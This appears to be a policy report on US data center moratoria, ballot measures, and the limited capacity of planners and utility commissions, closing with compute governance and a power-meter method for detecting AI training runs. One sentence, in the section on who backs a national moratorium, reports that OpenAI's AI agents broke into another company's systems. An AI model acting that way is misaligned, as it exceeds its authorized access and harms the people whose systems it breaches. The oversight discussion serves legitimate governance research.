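| Federation of American Scientists | Summer | Local ordinances and ballot measures | 42 |
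| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | Local data center moratoria | 54 |
| McGuireWoods | August | Local governments with bans or restrictions | Over 100 |
| Bommarito | April | Moratoria on data centers or energy projects | 222 |
| Miklian | October | Data center moratoria and other restrictions | 603 |

The Federation of American Scientists collected its 42 measures as a starting point for comparing their contents and did not try to find every such measure. They come from 24 states, and 33 date from 2026. Fourteen are moratoria, and the stated reason for nearly all of these is that the code does not yet define or address data centers. Another 23 are zoning ordinances, which often confine data centers to industrial districts and require a special permit. Nine of these ordinances define "data center" in the local code for the first time.

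Even the longest list of moratoria is probably far too short. In the University of Michigan's spring 2026 survey, 39 percent of the state's jurisdictions had a moratorium. Michigan has more than 1,800 local governments and 72 percent of them responded, which implies several hundred moratoria in that state alone, but Bommarito had found 34 there by the end of April. Some officials may have counted an informal halt, but many moratoria are also hard to find. According to the inventory's *Methodology*, local governments sometimes post them online but more often list them in a meeting agenda.

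### Early restrictions and construction

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, conducted the largest study of whether local restrictions affect what developers build. He combined four lists of proposed data centers and merged entries for the same campus, which left 2,191 projects. He then matched these by county with 603 restrictions from an updated version of Bommarito's inventory. Localities in 445 counties had adopted the restrictions since January 2017, and 534 of the 603 date from 2026.

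Of the 445 counties, 256 (57.5 percent) had no data center project on record. Another 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, and in the rest the project came later or its date was unclear. This fits the Michigan survey, in which far more places had paused than had heard from a developer. The share with no project is probably somewhat too high, because projects under nondisclosure agreements may not appear on any public list for months.

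Counties with a project were still more likely to have a restriction (27 percent, compared with 10 percent of counties without a project). They also tended to act quickly. About 0.1 percent of counties adopted their first restriction in a typical month, but in counties where a project was announced, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the month of the announcement and the five months after it.

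Miklian studied construction on the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a locality in the project's county adopted a restriction in the first six months after the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 projects (16 percent), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Most of that 31-point gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left them ten months at most to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap shrank to 7.9 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.8 points less construction to 2.0 points more, so the data are consistent with a large effect, a small one or none. In the introduction, Miklian calls early restrictions the most effective at halting construction, a stronger claim than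 this estimate supports.

He also expected early restrictions to matter most where residents had already organized. The result was the opposite.

| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | (comparison group) |
| Early restriction, opposition on record beforehand | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
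| Early restriction, no opposition on record beforehand | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

The two groups with early restrictions differ by 18.8 points, with an interval of 6.7 to 31.1. Miklian's explanation is that residents often organize after a developer files for a permit, when a pause on new applications may no longer affect the project. If he is right, recorded opposition is partly a sign that a project is already well advanced, and the difference does not necessarily mean that opponents were ineffective.

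Gaps in the record could also produce this pattern. The data include only opposition that someone reported, and the places with none on record tended to have less local news. Construction may go unreported there too. Only 39 projects had no recorded opposition, so three missed starts would raise the share that began construction from 3 percent to 10. The opposition records are also shaky. When language models checked 100 entries from one of the four sources, the excerpts fully supported the naming of the opposition group in seven entries and partly supported it in ten.

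Miklian lists other weaknesses. He matched projects and restrictions by county, but a city's moratorium does not apply to a site outside the city. The Nebius project in Independence counts as restricted even though the city exempted it. The restriction also often came too late to have affected the outcome. Of the 24 restricted projects that developers canceled, ten were canceled before the restriction and six in the same month. Of the 18 that started, two started before the restriction, one started after it, and the other 15 have no start date.

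The undercount could also make any real effect look smaller than it is, because if hundreds of moratoria are missing from the inventory, some of the 788 comparison projects were in places that also had moratoria. The study is good evidence of where and when localities act. In a year or two, it will provide better evidence of whether their action stops construction, since only 15 of the restricted projects now have a full year of follow-up.

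### New York's statewide pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause data center permits statewide. The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It covers new applications and any that the department had not yet declared complete (Cuddy & Feder, *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the legislature had passed a broader bill, a one-year pause on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026).

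Data centers asked to connect more than 8 gigawatts to New York's grid in 2025 (DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026)). The state's pause on permits for large data centers lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which studies the effects of the whole industry rather than one project. The statement must cover the grid, water, air quality and the communities near the sites. Governor Hochul expected it to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

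Most local moratoria end on a fixed date whether or not the rules are ready. Only 13.5 percent of the moratoria Bommarito analyzed end on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. New York's pause has no fixed end, so a slow study would prolong it and developers would bear the cost of the delay. A slow study is a real risk because New York Focus described the department writing it as short of staff in 2024. The legislature's bill would have given a similar study to the environmental agency.

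Lawmakers in fourteen states introduced bills in 2026 to pause data centers. Maine's legislature passed its bill on April 14, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later (Stateside, *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, 2026).

### The November 2026 ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 questions about data centers. Miklian found that every result favored restriction.

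| Type of question | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoria or conditions on developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permissions or project arrangements | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory, in favor of restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory, in favor of development | 7 | All failed |

The restrictive side won between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. Party made little difference. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match with 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. The restrictive side won 80 percent in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump took 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris took 65 percent.

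Questions tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a fight, so these 39 places are not typical. But a May 2026 Gallup poll also found that seven in ten Americans did not want a data center built near them, according to the National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026). In June, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, the first that American voters enacted directly.

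Some of the votes concerned single sites. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected all four rezonings put to them. A rezoning board would normally hold a hearing and read a staff report before deciding, whereas voters could rely on whatever they had heard during the campaign. Not every state allows such votes. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a referendum on a data center zone in Frederick County, holding that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum.

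Two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported a measure requiring voter approval before the city can offer a data center developer any tax incentive. This leaves more room for judgment than a moratorium. The city can still negotiate, but it has to persuade the public that the deal is good.

### What localities had when the pause ended

Most pauses have not ended yet. Of Miklian's 603 restrictions, 502 were still in force and localities had extended another 46. Newer measures had replaced 30, 19 had expired, and localities had rescinded six. The 30 that were replaced make up a little over half of the 55 that ended, but only 5 percent of the total.

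The table compares places with a recorded outcome or a recorded lack of one. Boulder County's result comes from the county's *DC-26-0003* (2026), Groton's from the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, and those for the other completed or lapsed pauses from Bommarito.

| Place | Pause | Rules afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, Michigan | 90 days, lifted in under five weeks | New zoning district for technology |
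| Social Circle, Georgia | 90 days, extended once | Special use permit required |
| Coweta County, Georgia | 180 days | Permanent data center ordinance |
| Boulder County, Colorado | Six months from June 2026 | Limits on where and at what scale data centers may be built, approved November 10 |
| Groton, Connecticut | One year, for buildings over 5,000 square feet | Ban on those over 12,500 square feet |
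| Douglas and Troup Counties, Georgia | 90 days each | Apparently none |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days, extended to over a year | Commissioners rejected the draft |

A pause can therefore produce rules, sometimes quickly. But none of these outcomes is a gain in staff, and neither inventory records whether localities hired anyone. In Logan County, Colorado, the two-person office that worked on the rules would also have to apply them.

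The best-documented success predates the AI boom. East Wenatchee, Washington, adopted temporary rules in 2018 when cryptocurrency miners began requesting large amounts of power. The city held public workshops and consulted the local public utility district. In 2019 it adopted permanent limits on location and noise, and required the utility district to verify that it has enough capacity for each project. The capacity requirement helped fill gaps in expertise as well as authority, because engineers who already worked on the local grid would assess whether there was enough power.

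White County, Indiana, also wrote rules that a small staff could check. It allows generator testing only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. and requires generators to meet the strict Tier 4 emission standard, which a planner can confirm from the equipment's certification. The county also requires water studies, but someone has to evaluate those.

DeKalb County spent much longer and ended with no rules. It paused applications in July 2025 after a proposal for a million-square-foot campus. Staff drafted rules with the county's water department, the regional planning commission, Georgia Power and data center developers, according to the staff report (DeKalb County, 2026). The draft confined data centers to industrial areas and required a special permit in most cases. In December, Commissioner Ted Terry expected a vote in January and told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that there would then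 be little reason to keep the moratorium.

DeKalb County's commissioners first deferred the rules until August, then reconsidered and unanimously rejected them on June 23, 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). The county had already extended the moratorium to September 30. In a statement after the vote, *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026), the county conceded that the project had not captured all the community's concerns but called the research valuable. Staff had probably learned a good deal in that year, though partly from the companies the rules would govern. The county ended up without rules because the commissioners rejected them, and more planners might not have changed that.

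Other local governments have extended their moratoria. Larimer County, Colorado, whose code had no data center rules, adopted a moratorium in January 2026 and has since extended it to February 2027 (Larimer County, 2026). Palm Springs, California, extended a 45-day moratorium to two years (Ramirez, 2026, *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*). An extension can mean that staff are working carefully or that nobody has started. In one Kansas county that extended its moratorium to June 2027, the planning commission's chairman said the commission was still deciding whether to base restrictions on power draw, cooling, size, location or appearance (Hillsboro Star-Journal, 2026, *County extends data center moratorium*). An engineer could quickly explain which of these affect noise and water use.

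Local governments can also make procedural mistakes when they write new rules. Jones County, Georgia, had to rescind its data center amendments in November 2025 because it had not given proper public notice. It passed new ones 5–0 in January, with help from an attorney and the county's development authority, though some residents had wanted a moratorium instead (Middle Georgia CEO's *Jones County Commissioners Approve New Data Center Text Amendment Amid Tension* (2026)).

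### Refusing a project and judging one

A board with the legal power to refuse a data center can do so by majority vote, but it needs expertise to judge one, and local governments do not always have both. Loudoun County, Virginia, has hosted data centers for decades and its staff know them well, but the county has said it has no legal authority to impose a blanket moratorium. In March 2025 it ended by-right approval in key industrial districts, while letting applications it had accepted before February continue under the old rules. Many Michigan townships have a moratorium in force but no experience with data centers.

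Replacing by-right approval with a special permit, as Social Circle did, lets officials refuse projects and set conditions. It also adds work for staff, who must then advise a board on noise, water and power. Unless the new rules also charge developers for outside reviewers, a successful moratorium can widen a small office's capacity gap.

Simple limits save towns the work of judging each project. Anyone can check Groton's 12,500-square-foot limit from a floor plan. But the limit would block a large, quiet, air-cooled building and allow a small, noisy one, so the town gives up some good projects along with the bad.

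Developers often threaten to build elsewhere. Miklian points out that this threat has no force in a place that would be glad to see them go. It still works on a county that needs the tax revenue. Such a county has to know how much water and power a campus will use, and how much noise it will make, before it can tell a good offer from a bad one.

A refusal can also shift the problem to a neighboring jurisdiction. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoria push investment toward places with more predictable rules. Bommarito found that the developer may instead turn to a neighboring county, which then often adopts its own pause for the same reason. In Iowa, Linn County paused applications in the summer of 2026. Waterloo, a city in another county, did the same seven weeks after a public radio report on Linn County's pause. By then Waterloo had offered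 a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

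## What has been tried to close the gap

A moratorium gives a planning office more time, but not an engineer or a second source of figures. States and localities have tried other ways to fill those gaps, and some states have moved the decision to a different body.

| Remedy | Staff | Independent information | Legal authority | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commission posts | Adds | Adds some, if staff can run their own models | No change | Approved in Wisconsin |
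| Fees on applicants or large customers | Adds, if the reviewer gets the money | Adds, if they buy an outside review | No change | Some localities; a proposal for commissions |
| Reporting laws | No change | Adds | Adds a right to the data | Pennsylvania, 2026 |
| Payment of outside groups | No change | Adds | No change | 13 states |
| Guides and model ordinances | No change | Little about the project at hand | Adds, once a board adopts the rules | Widely available |
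| State siting body | Depends on its budget | Depends on its powers | Moves from locality to state | New York and Michigan, for energy projects |
| AI review tools | Saves hours | No new facts | No change | Early use and tests, on other kinds of documents |

### New posts and better tools

The 23 new posts at Wisconsin's utility commission would raise its total by 14 percent if that total has stayed about the same since the state's 2023–25 budget. That budget funded the equivalent of 162.75 full-time posts, according to the Wisconsin legislature's budget summary. This was one more than before, though the governor had asked for 7.5 more. At the roughly $183,000 per post that Maryland's commission spends, the 23 new posts would cost about $4.2 million a year.

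The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin has a budget of about $39 million for fiscal 2027, most of it from fees that utilities pay (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). In its last two-year budget request, the commission asked for no money from the state's general fund. New analyst positions therefore don't compete with schools for tax money, though the legislature still has to approve them.

The approval is too recent for any effect to show in the commission's orders, but two earlier decisions suggest where more staff might help. In May 2025 the commission approved two gas plants for the utility We Energies, part of a plan costing more than $2 billion to meet rising demand. It did not settle what data centers would pay for their power until April 2026, when it rewrote the utility's proposed tariff after a year-long review (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center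 Tariff*, 2026). With more analysts, it might have been able to decide both questions together.

The new staff will not have new powers. Many states require utilities to file long-range plans for commission review, and some commissions can use these reviews to decide which power plants a utility adds or closes. Wisconsin's legislature abolished that process in the late 1990s, and the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin says it does not prescribe what kind of plant a utility seeks to build, so its analysts will mostly examine plants that a utility has already chosen.

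Software can be a cheaper way to get independent information. According to a legislative summary, one Wisconsin budget item provides $170,000 a year for engineering modeling software, less than the cost of one position in Maryland. Wisconsin's commission planned to use the software to check utilities' construction applications and run its own studies. Georgia's commission staff lacked some of the software they needed to check Georgia Power's forecast.

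### Fees and reporting laws

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that states charge data centers and other large customers for the extra work they create for utility commissions. This is still a proposal. A hypothetical fee of $1,000 per megawatt would raise $1 million from a gigawatt campus, enough for about five posts at Maryland's cost per post. The state would need to collect the fee at the application stage, because many projects never get further.

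New York has a similar fee for energy projects. Developers who apply to the state's siting office pay a fee based on the plant's generating capacity for large renewable projects, or on the length of the line for transmission projects. The fees go into an account that the office uses to pay local agencies to take part in the case. The system doesn't cover data centers, but it could be copied for them with little change because their applications also state a capacity in megawatts.

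In March 2026, the Texas utility commission proposed a different kind of fee, a non-refundable charge for large customers to connect to the grid. It dropped the charge in September and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. A charge like this discourages developers from reserving power they will never use, but it pays for public review only if the reviewers receive the money.

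Pennsylvania has instead required more information. Under a July 2026 law, data centers must report their energy use to the state every year, and PJM, the regional grid operator, must tell state regulators more about how it forecasts demand (DiGangi 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*). After a few years, regulators could compare the load developers announced with the actual load, as Georgia's staff did. The reports will come too late to help with the first campuses, because a data center has no energy use to report until it opens.

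### Paying outside groups to take part

Some states pay intervenors, such as consumer groups and local governments, for lawyers and expert witnesses, because most of the evidence in a docket comes from the utility and intervenors need this help to challenge that evidence. Utilities usually fund the payments and recover the cost from their customers.

*Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 states with active intervenor compensation programs and seven that have the authority to run one but don't use it. Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Virginia are in neither group, although their commissions handle some of the country's largest data center cases. The Federation of American Scientists counts only 16 states with authority and eight with active programs. Those figures are probably out of date, since an older NARUC scan also found 16 states, according to Daily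 Energy Insider's *NARUC reports examine intervenor compensation, engagement with consumer advocates*.

A state can authorize payments to intervenors and never make any. Alaska's commission set up a procedure for requesting them in 1980, received three requests over the next 30 years and denied them all. Colorado passed a law in 1996, but its standard is so strict that the commission has never granted a request. Rhode Island's program is still only a proposal. The state's 2027 budget requires the commission to explore a program and make recommendations, according to the Acadia Center's *Promoting Intervenor Support in Rhode Island* (2026).

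California pays groups that take part in a case only after it ends, and only for work that made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. One frequent participant calculated that it is paid, on average, about 30 months after a case opens. Groups without savings borrow at 9 or 10 percent. A group that borrows $100,000 at 10 percent for two years owes $20,000 in interest, so it can lose money even if the commission pays for every hour it claimed.

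The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) is supposed to decide intervenor compensation claims within 75 days. A state audit found that it did so for 6 percent of claims between 2008 and 2012. *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), the commission's list of claims, shows that on July 7, 2026 staff still had a $91,724.58 claim that the Center for Biological Diversity filed in October 2024. A commission's limited capacity can thus delay a program meant to make up for it.

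Maine used to pay intervenors at the end of a case, and nobody applied. In 2024 it began offering money at the start, but by May 2026 it had received only one request, which it granted. Idaho caps funding at $40,000 per case for all intervenors combined, whatever the size of the case. At $250 an hour, that would buy 160 hours of expert work. A serious challenge to one of the large-load contracts that Idaho's commission must now approve could use that up quickly.

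Michigan has the best evidence of savings. An independent board grants about $2.1 million a year, and groups can draw up to 85 percent of a grant as they spend it. The board estimates that two groups with grants totaling $150,700 helped save customers $124 million in one Consumers Energy rate case. The board was judging its own program, and the attorney general's office, which receives about $1.9 million a year from the same fund, also argues for lower rates. But even if the two groups deserve credit for only 1 percent of the savings, their share would be $1.24 million, about eight times what they received.

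None of that helped outside groups test the power contracts for the Oracle and OpenAI campus in Saline Township. Michigan's commission approved the contracts without a contested case, so even a group with money for an expert had no right to demand the utility's documents.

In Minnesota's smaller program, utilities paid intervenors $124,318 in 2024 and $20,207 in 2025, and the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission had ordered no payments in 2026 as of July 1, according to its *Report to the Legislature on Operation of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026). Four nonprofits received the money, for cases on electric rates, service quality, winter shutoffs and gas planning. None of the cases was about data centers. In the gas case, the Citizens Utility Board of Minnesota wrote the first draft of the planning framework that the other parties then discussed.

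Minnesota's commission can pay an intervening group only if the commission adopted at least part of the group's position. A group that hires an expert to challenge a load forecast and loses gets nothing, even if it turns out to be right five years later. Illinois dropped a similar rule in 2025. Because of Minnesota's rule, the commission's report describes only successes, so it can't show how often paid intervenors improve a decision. Connecticut has commissioned an outside evaluation of its own program, expected by the end of 2026, which may give a more independent measure.

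Wisconsin's legislature set aside $542,500 a year for intervenors in the 2025–27 budget, less than the governor had sought, according to RENEW Wisconsin's *Clean Energy Legislative Update* (2025). The state's utility commissioners decide who gets the money. Advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that the commissioners' politics affected whether environmental groups counted as representing the public. The Michigan board that awards such funding avoids this problem because its members can't have recent financial ties to utilities and don't decide the cases.

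The Environmental Defense Fund, which published *Powering Participation* with the nonprofit Gridworks, helps community members testify in utility cases, so it has an interest in finding that such testimony works. The report does include objections from interviewees. One valued intervenors' perspectives but said inexperienced ones slow everything down, and others described duplicate arguments and a few groups that joined only for the money.

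Indiana pays intervenors from a trust, without charging customers. The trust began in 1997 with $3 million from a settlement over the Marble Hill nuclear plant, which the utility had abandoned. The trust spends roughly what its investments earn and usually pays bills within 30 days. A settlement over an unneeded power plant for data centers could create a similar fund, but only after the expensive mistake had been made.

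### Guides and borrowed expertise

Guides are the cheapest remedy, and most officials in the Michigan survey wanted guidance on negotiating with developers. A model ordinance can also save a small office weeks of drafting. It can supply the definition of "data center" missing from many moratoria, or the authority to demand a heat study, which Palm Beach County's code did not provide.

The same noise limit can work in many places because people hear similarly everywhere, but a water limit has to fit the local river. Planners can't use a guide to check whether the sound level in an applicant's study is correct. The evidence that guides help is mostly anecdotal. Logan County, for example, used borrowed material to write its rules.

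*A Guide for Public Utility Commissions*, which O'Quinn prepared for NARUC with federal money, lists the skills a commission needs to judge utilities' plans for storms, wildfires and cyberattacks. It recommends data scientists, power systems engineers and forecasting specialists, and includes sample job descriptions. Much of this expertise would also help with data center cases. The job descriptions can help a commission recruit for a post it has never had before, but they don't address low pay, which was the problem at Maryland's commission.

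National laboratories, including Lawrence Berkeley, have for years used federal funding to train commission staff and answer their technical questions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a hub at one laboratory where commissions could get independent modeling of a utility's proposal at little or no cost. It also proposes federal grants and fellowships for commissions. The hub would address the most serious shortage, that of specialists in AI campuses' power demand. Few states can afford to employ one full time, but a national team could examine dozens of forecasts a year.

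States could lend experts to counties in the same way. The Wisconsin Legislature has authorized the utility commission to give local governments technical help, and to charge for it, but only for energy efficiency and renewable energy planning. The commission would need broader authority to help a township with a data center application. East Wenatchee, Washington, already borrows expertise this way from its public utility district.

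### State siting bodies and deadlines

Moving the decision to the state can make better use of scarce experts. Michigan's 1,800 local governments can't each employ an acoustic engineer, but a state office could hire several, who would gain experience with each application. Local knowledge is harder to replace. Westbrook and colleagues point out that residents may know about cemeteries, wildlife and land uses that state databases miss.

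New York and Michigan have passed laws that take siting power from local governments but give them money to argue their side. New York's siting office pays local agencies to take part in its cases. Michigan's Public Act 233 of 2023 lets the state utility commission approve large wind, solar and battery projects in some cases where a locality refuses. The developer must pay each affected locality up to $75,000, with a limit of $150,000 per project, to cover the cost of taking part in the case.

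Both laws cover energy projects. West Virginia's ban on local limits for data centers shows that a state can also take away local power to refuse a project without adding anyone to judge its noise or water use. The value of moving decisions to the state depends on whether the state body has more staff and better information than the locality it replaces, and whether it can still say no. State bodies don't always do better. Mississippi's environmental agency let xAI run dozens of turbines without a permit, and Louisiana's commissioners let Meta withhold its load calculations.

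Deadlines have similar effects. A developer with money at stake can fairly expect an answer within a reasonable time, and an open-ended review can amount to a refusal that no court can examine. But a shorter deadline does not add expertise. When Oklahoma cut its schedule for rate cases from 240 days to 180, its analysts lost a quarter of their time on each case. The division, already short-staffed, would need a third more analysts to put the same number of hours into each case. A state that wants to speed up decisions without weakening them would also have to pay for the extra analysts.

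### AI-assisted review

AI tools could save some of this time, and a few public bodies already use them for simpler checks. After the January 2025 fires, Los Angeles officials adopted software from Archistar that checks plans for rebuilding homes against local codes. For a data center, that kind of check covers work a planner can already do by hand, such as measuring setbacks on a drawing.

In 2024, researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested how well language models could extract the rules for wind farms from local ordinances. The method was 85 to 90 percent accurate, so it would make two or three mistakes on a code with 20 relevant rules. The same year, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested models on questions about federal environmental impact statements. The models did better on yes-or-no questions than on ones that required solving a problem.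 They also did better when software first found the relevant passages than when they received the whole document.

Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so both results probably understate how much AI could now help a reviewer. Neither test involved a developer's noise study or a utility's load forecast. A fair trial would give an AI tool old application files containing errors that experts had already found, then count the errors it caught and the false alarms it raised. Georgia's docket would be a good source, since staff found entries in the forecasting model that did not match signed contracts. Finding such mismatches mostly means comparing long documents, which current models do well.

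However well an AI tool reads documents, it can't supply facts they don't contain. Georgia's staff had the contracts because the commission could demand them, but an outside group using the same tool would have found the figures redacted. In DeSoto County, no software could have worked out the project's water use because the developer had not yet decided what to build.

AI also makes it cheaper for developers and utilities to produce long studies. If a developer can file 2,000 pages for what 200 used to cost, a county without AI review tools will fall further behind. Even with them, a county needs someone who can judge whether a flagged error matters and defend that judgment at a hearing.

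## Whether control of sites and power can serve as a safety lever

New analysts, reporting laws and better software would help a county or commission judge a data center's noise, water use and cost. Some researchers and lawmakers also want to use control over sites and electric power as a safety lever, a way to reduce the dangers of the AI systems themselves. To do this, a public body would need to know something about the AI on a site and have a legal right to act on that information.

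### The argument from computing power

The idea grew out of research on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. The best-known case for it, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rests on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep people from getting chips far more easily than it can keep them from copying data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can measure and verify it. A few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips, including their design. The paper argues that these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems companies build and when.

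That argument was mainly about chips. Land and electricity share only some of the same properties.

| Property | AI chips | Sites and grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Mostly once they are in a large building | Yes, from satellite images and permits |
| Countable | Yes | Megawatts yes, chips only roughly |
| Excludable | Yes, through sales and export rules | At one site, but the developer can try another |
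| Few suppliers | Yes | No, there are thousands of counties and utilities |

An infrastructure chokepoint is a physical input that a project needs and few parties control. AI chips fit that definition, farmland does not, and power falls in between. One utility usually controls the grid connection in a given area, and few areas can supply a gigawatt quickly. But a developer can install its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Southaven, and depend much less on the grid.

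Detectability needs less help from officials than the other three properties do. Epoch AI, a research group, finds and measures AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, as its *Methodology* explains. Its researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated from fan size that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. They estimate their database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Sometimes they can't tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because AI companies often keep their rental deals with cloud providers secret.

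An air permit application can show how many generators and buildings a developer plans before there is anything to photograph. A county that posts its permits online therefore adds to public knowledge about AI, even if its staff have never considered the subject.

Much of the newer research is about how governments could check compliance with an agreement to limit AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce international agreements, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts hardware measures by feasibility. National governments would have to set up most such schemes, since a county can't sign a treaty or inspect a chip factory.

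### Who wants to use sites or power for safety

The most far-reaching proposal is a national moratorium on AI data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March 2026 "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

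The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop both construction and upgrades. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release,
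- spread the economic gains from AI to workers, and
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment, taking subsidies or overriding the wishes of nearby communities, and make them create union jobs.

Under this design, no planner or utility commissioner would have to judge an AI model. The bill would use construction as leverage to get Congress to pass an AI law, and a federal reviewer would then judge the models. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center covering 11 items, such as water use, noise and wages, but not which models companies train there. The department could still issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

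Few members of Congress supported a national moratorium on new data centers in July, according to Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026). Support has grown since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members called for passage of a moratorium bill at an event hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called for a moratorium the week before.

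Many of these supporters are worried about something other than AI safety. Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, and air and water. Hawley has investigated OpenAI since its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, but his February data center bill is about electricity costs. Senator Raphael Warnock wants a moratorium in Georgia that would exempt projects that don't raise bills, pollute or involve secret deals, regardless of what the servers are used for. If Congress protected households from higher bills, part of this coalition might lose interest before anyone had dealt with the dangers of AI.

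The Trump administration opposes a pause and wants faster construction. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response." Hasan would make developers pay the added costs of power plants and power lines. That would address Pingree's objection about prices, but not Sanders's about safety.

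### What a power application reveals

A developer who asks a utility for 100 megawatts gives it at least a location and a load. The load roughly limits the number of AI chips the site can run. Nvidia has reportedly raised the power rating of its Rubin chip, now in full production, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. Servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses also need power, and Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center at its peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips alone, based on Nvidia's previous generation of equipment.

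The number of chips is then

chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

Supermicro, which makes AI servers, provides a separate check in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Its design fits 1,152 Rubin chips into a 5-megawatt unit, or about 4.3 kilowatts per chip with everything included.

| Assumption | Kilowatts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at 2.3 kilowatts, with nothing else on site | 2.3 | 43,500 |
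| Supermicro's complete design | 4.3 | 23,000 |
| Chips at 1.8 kilowatts, with Epoch AI's overhead | 4.4 | 22,800 |
| Chips at 2.3 kilowatts, with Epoch AI's overhead | 5.6 | 17,800 |

A 100-megawatt site could run about 18,000 to 23,000 Rubin chips, and a gigawatt campus about ten times as many. Older chips draw less power, so a site could run more of them, but each would do less computation. These estimates are closer to a maximum than a forecast, because Georgia's data centers used much less power than their developers had announced.

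Even a good count would not show whether a site will train a model that regulators worry about. New York's AI safety law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and California's law uses the same figure. Supermicro gives a peak speed for a rack of 72 Rubin chips that works out to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second per chip. Suppose that in training each chip sustains a fifth of that, or 10¹⁶. Then 20,000 chips would pass the threshold in

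10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁶) = 500,000 seconds

which is a little under six days. On the same assumptions, about 320 chips could do it in a year with less than 2 megawatts. Every hyperscale campus could cross the line, and so could many data centers too small to interest a utility commission. The threshold dates from a 2023 federal order, when chips were much slower.

The hardware also does not show whether a site is for training or for inference, which means running a finished model for users, because NVIDIA sells the same Rubin racks for both. An owner can switch a site from one to the other without filing anything with the utility, and the peak load in the application can be the same either way.

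Once a site is running, a fast power meter might be able to distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's load rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector on simulated data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and it mistook inference for training 1 percent of the time. The result still needs testing on a real facility, where other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the detector.

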